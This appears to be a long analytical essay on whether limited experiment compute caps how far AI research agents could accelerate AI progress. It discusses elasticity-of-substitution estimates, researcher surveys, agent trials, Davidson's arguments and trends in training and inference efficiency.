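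Another reader doubted that labs choose the mix of researchers and compute that minimizes cost. This reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, yet the company spends more on compute than on researchers. Whitfill and Wu agreed that the costs might not be as simple as a wage and a rental price. For example, the disruption from doubling a lab's staff every year would bias the estimate, and so would the discounts that large buyers of chips get.

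The discussion also led to a correction to the first version. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, so effective compute has been getting cheaper faster than rental prices show. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient in the example, effective compute would be 100 times cheaper, the amount per researcher would be up 5,000-fold, and σ would be 1.85 instead of 2.7. In the frontier version, the improvement cancels out because it helps the experiments and the frontier models equally.

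Even a perfect estimate would describe only human researchers, and Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike. AI researchers can be much faster than people and eventually better at choosing experiments, but the labs of 2014 to 2024 could not buy either quality in bulk. The history also includes no lab with 100 times the usual labour per chip, which is the case that matters for automated research.

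Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the frontier estimate when they posted the early version of their paper. They reasoned that if the regression without training compute were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the result. They admitted that this reasoning fails if both regressions are wrong, and they don't choose between the two estimates in the paper.

Other evidence gives the frontier version some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, many important advances would have looked unimpressive in small experiments. But labs may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger models and looking for what worked on them. A lab with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds of improvement.

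### What researchers expect

Asking researchers avoids the problem of missing data but relies on their intuition. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined each employee being replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. The copies had their own compute and took none from experiments, so the answers address only the scarcity of compute for experiments.

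| Researcher | Progress that would normally take longer | Implied speedup | Gain from running experiments at smaller scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2, 10 years in 4 or 5, 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 | More than from never having bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3, 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 | Massive |
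| 5 | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 | 15% to 20% |

The last column shows how much faster the experimental part of a project would go. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments that needed compute.

The researchers who were least and most optimistic about small experiments also gave the lowest and highest estimates of the overall speedup. The two versions of the regression reflect the same disagreement. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

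These answers are hard to turn into a value of σ because the result depends on how much weight labour is given. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a speedup of 2 from 900 times as much labour implies a σ of about 0.5, and a speedup of 20 implies 0.93. If labour has a weight of only 30%, the same speedups imply 0.67 and 1.2. A modest speedup could mean that labour can't replace experiments, or just that labour never mattered very much, and the answer to a single question isn't enough to tell which. Forethought also recruited the five through its interviewers' own networks, and describes them as most representative of people who expect fast progress.

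AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses similar answers, including how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute and how much it would speed up with unlimited coding labour. It warns that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One forecaster inferred an exponent of 0.43 for experiment compute from an earlier survey for AI 2027, which implies that a tenfold cut would slow research by a factor of about 2.7. The same forecaster estimated that a fully automated lab would slow down by a factor of about 3.3 if it lost four-fifths of its compute, because it would lose both experiments and AI researchers, and thought the true figure was probably somewhat higher.

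Asking researchers how much a cut in experiment compute would slow them down reveals surprisingly little about what would happen if labour became abundant. The developers' 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201. With the model's σ and its other default exponents, a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research 3.9-fold if that speedup is 2, and 2.0-fold if it is 201. So two researchers could give fairly similar answers about the cut and still disagree a hundredfold about the speedup from unlimited labour.

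Greater skill can also substitute for some experiments. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of the same experiments as a median one. A survey of 12 people for the project suggested that each further step up in skill brings roughly the same proportional gain, at least within the human range. Nobody knows whether this continues for AI systems much more skilled than the best human researchers.

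Larger surveys have asked less specific questions. In a survey of AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, those who used the most compute were the most worried that a lack of it would hold back their work. In 2019, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found that most of the experts they surveyed thought unlimited compute would speed up AI progress by at least 50%. Neither result provides an estimate of σ, but the first suggests that academics' answers may not apply to frontier labs, where researchers use far more compute than almost anyone else.

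### Trials with AI agents

The most direct way to test whether research labour can replace experiments is to hold the compute for experiments constant and vary the quality of the thinking. *TasteVal* does this on eight small research tasks, giving every researcher the same 40 GPU-hours. The best human expert needed only about 7% of the compute that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used to reach the same score. Compute efficiency on the tasks rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5.

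But better thinking has so far been much more useful for reaching a known score with fewer experiments than for reaching a better score with the same number. Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

*TasteVal* also tests whether models can predict experiment results without running anything. The models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and earlier results from the same project, then predicted each score. The paper measures error relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61, while random variation in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half the gap between those two errors, and would close 90% of it by late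 2030 if the trend continued. A lab could skip experiments whose results it can predict, though the most valuable experiments often have surprising results.

Thinking may substitute less well for experiments when success is harder to measure. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 had to build its own tests, and its compute efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had the scoring method. Still, frontier labs rarely have a scoring method as clean as the one in the original tasks.

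Planning can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. *PrimeScientist* (2026) gave two research agents 1 million tokens each per task on six tasks. The agent that spent more of its tokens on choosing directions made 112 attempts, compared with 158 for the other, and its results were comparable or better. This shows that planning can replace some experiments, but the trial limited tokens and didn't fix experiment compute, so it can't show how much compute the planning saved.

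*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examines compute use across 312 repeated runs of the same combinations of agent and model. Runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The correlation was positive for every combination, but much weaker among runs that had already used three-quarters of their budget. The agents chose how much compute to use, and an agent whose search is going well may keep going, so the correlation doesn't show that more compute would have raised the scores of runs that used less.

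None of these trials varies both inputs independently. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that charges agents for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops them when their budget runs out. Researchers can vary that budget while keeping the task the same, but to estimate σ they would also have to vary how much the agents think.

### How to measure it

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates of substitution inconclusive. They propose a randomised trial that would vary teams' staff and compute. The trial would need no data on wages or chip prices, and it wouldn't depend on labs normally choosing their inputs well. However, a lab might double a team's staff but won't multiply it by 100, and a doubling hardly distinguishes one value of σ from another. The table assumes equal weights, a fixed amount of experiment compute and no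 other diminishing returns.

| σ | Research with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.87 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

Doubling the labour would show whether σ is close to zero, but the results for σ = 0.87 and σ = 2.58 would differ by only about 5%, which random differences between research teams would easily hide. With 100 times the labour, the results would differ fivefold.

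Besides saving money, using AI labour instead of staff in the trial would let a lab give one group of agents 100 times as many tokens as another. The lab could test both amounts with large and small experiment budgets to see whether the extra thinking is worth more when experiments are plentiful. The trial would also measure the kind of labour that the forecasts are about. But if the extra tokens go to copies of one model that duplicate each other's work, the measured returns to labour will be low whatever σ is. Testing longer or faster thinking alongside extra copies would help to separate the effect of duplication from that of σ.

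Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers, and the informative question is how much more progress a lab would make if it doubled both researchers and compute. If a manager expects 1.5 times the progress from doubling researchers and 1.18 times from doubling compute, Cobb-Douglas predicts 1.77 times from doubling both. A higher answer suggests that researchers and compute are complements, and a lower one suggests that they are substitutes. Managers probably can't judge this precisely enough to give a useful estimate of σ, but labs could run the survey in a week, and it would at least show whether the people who allocate compute think they are short of experiments or of researchers.

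Finding out whether experiments must grow as frontier models do would take a separate test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a simple one. It added known algorithmic improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of the original's size, and measured how much extra compute an unimproved model would need to match each result. Repeating this at several larger sizes would show which improvements a lab could have discovered with little compute. A lab could also test its own unpublished methods by checking how often the ideas that worked best at small scale still worked best in its largest runs.

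## Does a shortage of experiments cap the speedup?

Agents take compute away from experiments, but this is usually a smaller worry than the scarcity of experiments itself. A lab whose agents need little compute gives up perhaps a tenth of its research output by running them. A fixed supply of experiments might cap the speedup from AI at a factor of six, at a factor of a hundred, or not at all, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

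### What agents take from experiments

At the end of 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, agents use 6% of OpenBrain's compute and experiments use 35%, so moving the agents' chips to experiments would raise experiment compute by about 17%. The AI Futures Model raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65, so research output would rise by at most 11% (1.17^0.65). Using those chips for agents therefore lowers OpenBrain's research output by about 10% in the worst case, where labour is so plentiful that only experiments matter. If labour and experiments still mattered equally, the loss would be about 5%.

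The loss grows quickly as agents need more compute to run. If the same agents needed five times as many chips, they would use 30% of OpenBrain's compute and leave 11% for experiments, and the worst-case loss would be 57%. If they needed seven times as many, they would use more compute than OpenBrain has for all its research.

The next table applies the AI Futures Model's equations, with equal weights, to a lab whose agents do 100 times as much work as its staff.

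| Share of research compute that the agents need | Speedup over having no agents | Loss compared with agents that need no compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 0% |
| 15% | 2.7 | 6% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 24% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 47% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 60% |
| 95% | 0.8 | 70% |

In the last row, the lab would do better with no agents at all. It could always run fewer, though, so crowding out can shrink the gain from agents but can't turn it into a loss. Protecting experiments too strictly can also be a mistake, because slow growth in K could itself hold research back, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

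Leading labs are probably nearer the top of the table. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If the number is 2 million and the lab employs 2,000 researchers, agents doing 100 times the staff's work would need a tenth of its compute, or perhaps a fifth of its research compute. But estimates of how many tokens match a day of human research differ about 50-fold, so nobody can rule out the lower rows.

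### The limit when labour is unlimited

The scarcity worry is about what happens when a lab has all the labour it could want. Let R be the speed of research compared with today's, and set research labour L and experiment compute E to 1 today. The CES function is then

R = [(1 − w) × L^ρ + w × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where w is again the weight on experiments. For complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With E still at 1, only the second term remains:

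R = w^(1/ρ)

For w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), so no number of agents could make research more than about 5.7 times as fast. At ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, there is no limit.

| ρ | σ | Limit if w = 1/3 | Limit if w = 1/2 | Limit if w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 1,200 | 87 | 14 |
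| 0 | 1 | None | None | None |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, would imply no limit and no speedup at all.

The weight w also affects the limit greatly, although debates usually focus on ρ. The weight measures how much 1% more experiment compute would add to research today. By the cost-share rule, a lab that spends twice as much on experiments as on labour has a w of about 2/3, which lowers the limit at ρ = −0.155 from 87 to 14.

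The AI Futures Model gives a 90% interval of 2 to 201 for the speedup from unlimited coding labour, which corresponds to values of w from 0.90 down to 0.44. This limit applies only to coding, so agents with better research taste could speed up research beyond it.

A high limit also takes an enormous amount of labour to approach. With equal weights and ρ = −0.155, 1,000 times as much labour makes research 13 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 43 times as fast, which is half the limit. At ρ = −0.4, 100 times as much labour makes research 3.9 times as fast, and the limit is 5.7.

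### Davidson's case against a low limit

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson sets out the objection in an intuitive form and an economic one, then argues against it. In the intuitive form, the sceptic says that a lab's chips can only run so many experiments. An optimist could accept this and still expect research to continue at its new, faster pace. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace would take more and more experiments, which a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't run.

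An Epoch AI post took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the economic form, an elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4, from which Davidson calculates a top speed of about six times today's. Davidson couldn't work out where the tenfold figure came from. Economists' estimates of ρ, as Davidson understands them, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives top speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's.

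Some of Davidson's counterarguments only make these estimates less certain. Economists find ρ hard to measure, and their data usually cover about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate of −0.4, but the true value could just as well be lower as higher.

Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers until they invent methods that suit it. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. This is a reasonable argument for a higher ρ, but testing a new way of doing research itself takes experiments.

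Davidson adds that, in the extreme case, enough AIs could work through a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning alone, so labour can in principle replace any experiment. This doesn't help a lab whose agents run on the same chips as its experiments, because an agent would use far more compute reasoning through a training run than the chips would use running it directly. Davidson agrees that this wouldn't be feasible in practice.

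A stronger argument is that economists' estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, progress would be about six times as fast. Smarter researchers learn more from each experiment, which eases the shortage. Faster thinking helps less, because training runs would still take just as long.

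Davidson's argument about the limit itself relies more on judgement. Davidson finds a top speed below 10 times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, given everything abundant labour could do to improve experiments. With equal weights, this makes values of ρ below about −0.3 implausible and values below −0.2 somewhat implausible.

Forethought's interviews with five AI researchers provide a rough check. The researchers estimated how much faster progress would be with 900 times as much labour, and the geometric mean of their answers was 5. Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) converts this to 10 for software alone, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. With equal weights, a tenfold speedup from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −0.2 and a limit of 32. That is the bottom of the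 range Davidson considers most likely. If copies duplicated some of each other's work, reducing the 900 to an effective 230, ρ would be closer to −0.1 and the limit would be around 400. The interviews are therefore hard to reconcile with a limit of 6, but they are consistent with either 32 or 400.

### Ways around expensive experiments

Davidson's most important counterargument is that labs need experiments, not compute as such. If better software doubles both the experiments and the agents that a lab's chips can run, research also doubles, whatever the value of ρ, which removes the limit.

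A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to frontier scale count. If each one uses 1% of the lab's compute, the lab can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its software becomes. Henry Josephson, in a guest article for Epoch AI, calls the usefulness of small experiments a crux of the debate.

Davidson answers that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible, yet progress hasn't slowed. But research labour grew over the same period. If the number of near-frontier experiments halved while labour grew tenfold, the CES function with ρ = −0.4 would still give 46% more research. The past decade is therefore compatible with a fairly low limit on the speedup, and Davidson accepted much of this in a later discussion.

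Labs could try to get around the shortage in three main ways:

- **Smaller experiments.** Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. They also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works as the frontier moves up. The limited data suggest to them that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.
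- **Better choice of experiments.** Agents could design more informative tests, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. If this doubled what a lab learns from each experiment, it would double the limit too. But good judgement comes partly from past results, and results from small or old models may be a poor guide to methods that work only at frontier scale.
- **Work that needs little compute.** Agents could improve the software around a model, or have models produce data to train their successors. Davidson argues that a lab needs only one such route to succeed, whereas the objection requires all of them to run short of compute. However, a lab still has to check that each improvement helps its largest models.

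Another problem with relying on work that needs little compute, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that it may produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two parts of training use equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one of them without large experiments. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and even reducing its compute use to zero would only double the overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in speeding up inference, and less with new model architectures.

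Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the related concern that fast software progress may be hard without larger training runs, however well a lab chooses its experiments, if the most important innovations are those whose benefits depend on scale. Epoch AI calls the evidence shaky and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome the problem.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The exact value in this range matters well before labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which is when Davidson says it starts to make much difference. With 1,000 times as much labour, research is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. With 100,000 times as much, it is 20 times as fast at −0.2 and 316 times as fast at 0.

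Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that increase would take about five years. Davidson presents the note as rough research and the numbers as very tentative.

### Are labour and compute balanced today?

A limit of 5.7 depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight today. A commenter on Davidson's note objected to that weighting by imagining a lab with today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone at Bob's lab could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. That conclusion is absurd, because real labs already make progress far more than four times as fast as he does.

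The mistake is giving labour and compute equal weights for a lab that has far too little labour. Suppose a real lab has 1,000 researchers and a good balance of labour and compute, and Bob supplies one ten-thousandth of its labour. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more compute would raise research at Bob's lab by about 0.025%, so the correct weight on compute, w, is 2.5%. With that weight, the limit is about 10,600 times Bob's speed.

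Davidson replied that today's labs don't look like Bob's. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either would evidently be useful. That supports the view that the two are roughly balanced, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish w = 1/3 from w = 2/3. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 243 if w is 1/3 and 7.6 if w is 2/3.

The commenter also challenged the formula itself. The compute available for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a severe constraint, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, which they clearly aren't. Davidson found this convincing against values of ρ below −0.2, provided that experiments of any size count. The argument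 is weaker if only near-frontier experiments count, because their number has changed much less and labs have to keep buying compute just to maintain it.

The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but slower, less able staff, and argued that if it would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then much faster and abler staff should make OpenAI at least ten times as fast. The CES function doesn't have this symmetry. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth makes research about four times slower, but increasing it tenfold makes research only 2.4 times as fast. A sceptic can therefore agree that worse staff would slow research severely and still expect a much smaller effect from better staff.

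### From a fast start to an explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at a lab and supplies 900 times as much labour, as in the interviews. They hold the lab's compute fixed and assume σ is 1, so a shortage of experiments never sets a hard limit.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers gave speedups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question, and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation gave 15. They chose a lower median to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

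| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of overall progress, about half of which has come from more compute. Software alone therefore has to average 6 times its recent speed to fit three years into one, and 20 times to fit ten years into one. Using the CES function instead of Cobb-Douglas changes how much labour this takes. The figures below assume equal weights and ignore that ideas get harder to find.

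| ρ | Labour needed for 6 times the speed | Labour needed for 20 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 times | 400 times |
| −0.155 | 72 times | 6,400 times |
| −0.2 | 100 times | 110,000 times |
| −0.4 | Impossible | Impossible |

A shortage of experiments makes little difference to the chance of making three years of progress in one year unless ρ is well below −0.2. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year is much more sensitive, because lowering ρ slightly, from 0 to −0.155, raises the labour required 16-fold.

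Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from data on computer vision and adjust upwards for better capabilities and post-training, which brings r to about 4. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because past researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which a lab with fixed chips can't do. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for the discoveries that labs will make before full automation.

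Fixed compute already cuts r by more than half in their model. But the model also assumes that 1% more labour adds the same percentage to research after a 900-fold increase in labour as before it. With equal weights and ρ = −0.155, which imply a limit of 87, 1% more labour would add only 0.26% to research at that point, down from 0.5%. This would cut r almost in half again, from 1.2 to about 0.6. Across Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, the chance that progress keeps accelerating would fall from 58% to 28%, though the lab would still get a large initial speedup.

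The estimates of r are uncertain even before this correction. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that estimates for three areas of AI range from below 1 to above 1, and that the measures of both research inputs and results are weak. Chan and colleagues put the central estimates from that work at 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

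Experiments also take time, which can slow research no matter how many chips a lab has. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the lab uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and found that the results hardly changed.

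### Evidence from 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much labour must have increased to produce this speedup. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms sped up, they must have improved 2 to 3 times as fast as before. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, that requires the square of the speedup in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks labour may now need to increase about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12-fold.

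These figures are evidence against the lowest limits on the speedup, such as the twofold limit that a ρ of −1 implies with equal weights. But they are too imprecise to show which of the values of ρ that people argue about is right. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, 2.8 times at −0.2 and 3.2 times at 0.

The room left for further gains varies far more with ρ. Once a lab has ten times its original labour, adding unlimited labour could make research at most another 2.3 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and another 11.5 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, with no limit at ρ = 0. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. At ρ = −0.4, a shortage of experiments would keep it from compounding for long unless the lab got more chips or learned more from each experiment.

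The next tenfold increase in labour would be more informative. If Anthropic's labour went from 10 to 100 times its original level with the same experiment compute, research would become a further 1.6 times faster at −0.4, 2.2 times at −0.2 and 3.2 times at 0. Anthropic would have to hold its experiment compute steady or correct for any increase, because new chips would also speed up research and could make the limit look higher than it is.

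## What happens to the split if running models gets cheaper faster than training them?

Better software can make a lab's agents cheaper to run, its experiments cheaper, or both. If both get cheaper at the same rate, the best split doesn't change. If agents get cheaper faster, the lab should move chips to experiments when labour and experiments are complements, and to agents when they are substitutes. AI systems are already making inference cheaper, but the available measurements don't show that inference is improving faster than training.

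### Three ways software gets better

If inference gets cheaper at a given capability, a lab needs fewer chips to run an equally good agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its July 2026 family, matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. If price is proportional to chip time, a lab that moved its agents from GPT-5.5 to Terra could run twice as many, or run the same number and give half of K to experiments.

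When training a model to a given capability takes less compute, a lab can run more experiments at that level. But labs mostly use such gains to train better models with the same compute, so an experiment that has to use 1% of a frontier run's compute needs as much as before. Models that need less training compute are also usually smaller, so agents tend to take less compute to run too.

More capable models do better work and choose better experiments, but they often cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. A lab that always gives its agents the newest model could end up with fewer agents on the same chips.

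| Gain | Agents on the same chips | Experiments on the same chips | Size an experiment must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference at a given capability | More | Unchanged, unless the experiments consist of inference | Unchanged |
| Cheaper training to a given capability | Somewhat more, if models shrink | More at a given capability | Smaller at a given capability, unchanged near the frontier |
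| More capable models | Often fewer, but each does better work | Unchanged, but agents choose them better | Larger near the frontier, if the new models took more compute |

### How fast each is improving

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. The figures below are factors per year, so 3 means the same result takes a third of the compute, or costs a third as much, a year later.

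| What got cheaper | Factor per year | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale, 2012–2023 | 1.5 | Not given | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Pretraining at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Not given | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Pretraining to a fixed performance, 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.5–64 | Epoch AI |
| Training to a fixed time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 | Whitfill and colleagues |
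| Training to a fixed capability score, 2025 estimate | 6 | 2–50 | Epoch AI |
| All training, 2026 best guess | 10 | 2–50 | Epoch AI |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5–10 | 1.7–31, depending on the score | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same for open models, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | Gundlach and colleagues |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the small-scale and frontier rates. The researchers retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved about the same proportion at every size they tested. The exception was the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM architecture at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at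 a harder one. The gain from switching architecture grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023.

That switch and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the efficiency gain at 2023 scale, measured on a log scale. The total gain is about 3,360-fold over 11 years, compared with less than 100-fold at small scale. The frontier rate of 2.1 is a little below the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same research, and it depends on extrapolating to runs at least ten thousand times larger than any in the experiments.

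Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that ten times more training compute lengthens a model's time horizon about 2.8-fold. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Their estimate includes post-training, but it comes from comparing models of different sizes within only two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons have grown faster than extra compute alone would explain, and the paper attributes the remainder to better algorithms.

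Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year also tries to include post-training, for which little public data exists. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. Efficiency estimates based on loss therefore miss any gains there. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, then weights the levels by judgement to get the 60-fold figure. But Epoch AI warns that studies of this type often fit each trend line to only a handful of models, and lists a median of 16-fold for this one.

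Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured how fast the inference cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the tokens a model used by the lowest price on the market at the time. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Research agents need models near the top of the range, where the cost fell fastest, though part of the decline came from competition between sellers.

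### Why the two rates are hard to compare

Training figures measure compute, while most inference figures measure prices, which also reflect chip costs and profit margins. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. That median covers whatever models were on sale, so it doesn't show how the price of a fixed level of capability changed. A lab with a fixed stock of chips gains nothing from cheaper chips or thinner margins, so the 3.2-fold rate for open models is the most relevant.

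Developers can also use more compute in training so that the finished model needs less to run. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute tenfold. Measures of inference efficiency count this as progress even if nobody has discovered anything. Estimates of training efficiency are flawed too, because they usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger model it was distilled from.

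Reasoning models moved the trade-off the other way. Epoch AI estimated that early ones did as well on some benchmarks as if they had been trained with about ten times more compute, but they use far more tokens per answer. A lab that switched its agents to such a model would have better agents but could run fewer of them on the same compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates: a halving of training compute every 8 months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive of a fourfold improvement each year, and a threefold annual fall in inference costs. The last two correspond to halvings every 6 and 7.5 months. The three rates are similar, but they are for different quantities, and simple scaling rules wouldn't predict equal rates.

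The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, which grows with about the square root of training compute. If a given capability takes 10 times less training compute, the model can be about 3.2 times smaller and use 3.2 times less compute per token. Epoch AI's tenfold rate for training would therefore account for the whole 3.2-fold rate for inference. Both figures are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence, but this relationship means that inference could be getting cheaper more slowly than training, the reverse of this section's premise.

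### Why AI may improve inference first

AI-led research could change this, because improvements to inference are easier to check than improvements to training. An agent can test a faster kernel, the low-level code that does a model's arithmetic on a chip, by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs and speed. This can take minutes on a single chip. Testing a new training method requires training a model, often several times to rule out luck, and then checking whether the gain lasts at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better, which no small experiment would identify as improvements.

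OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 is the best public example of AI improving its own inference. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. The company says its kernel work cut the full cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI also invested in tools to verify code like this, including an open-source program that tests whether kernels calculate correctly.

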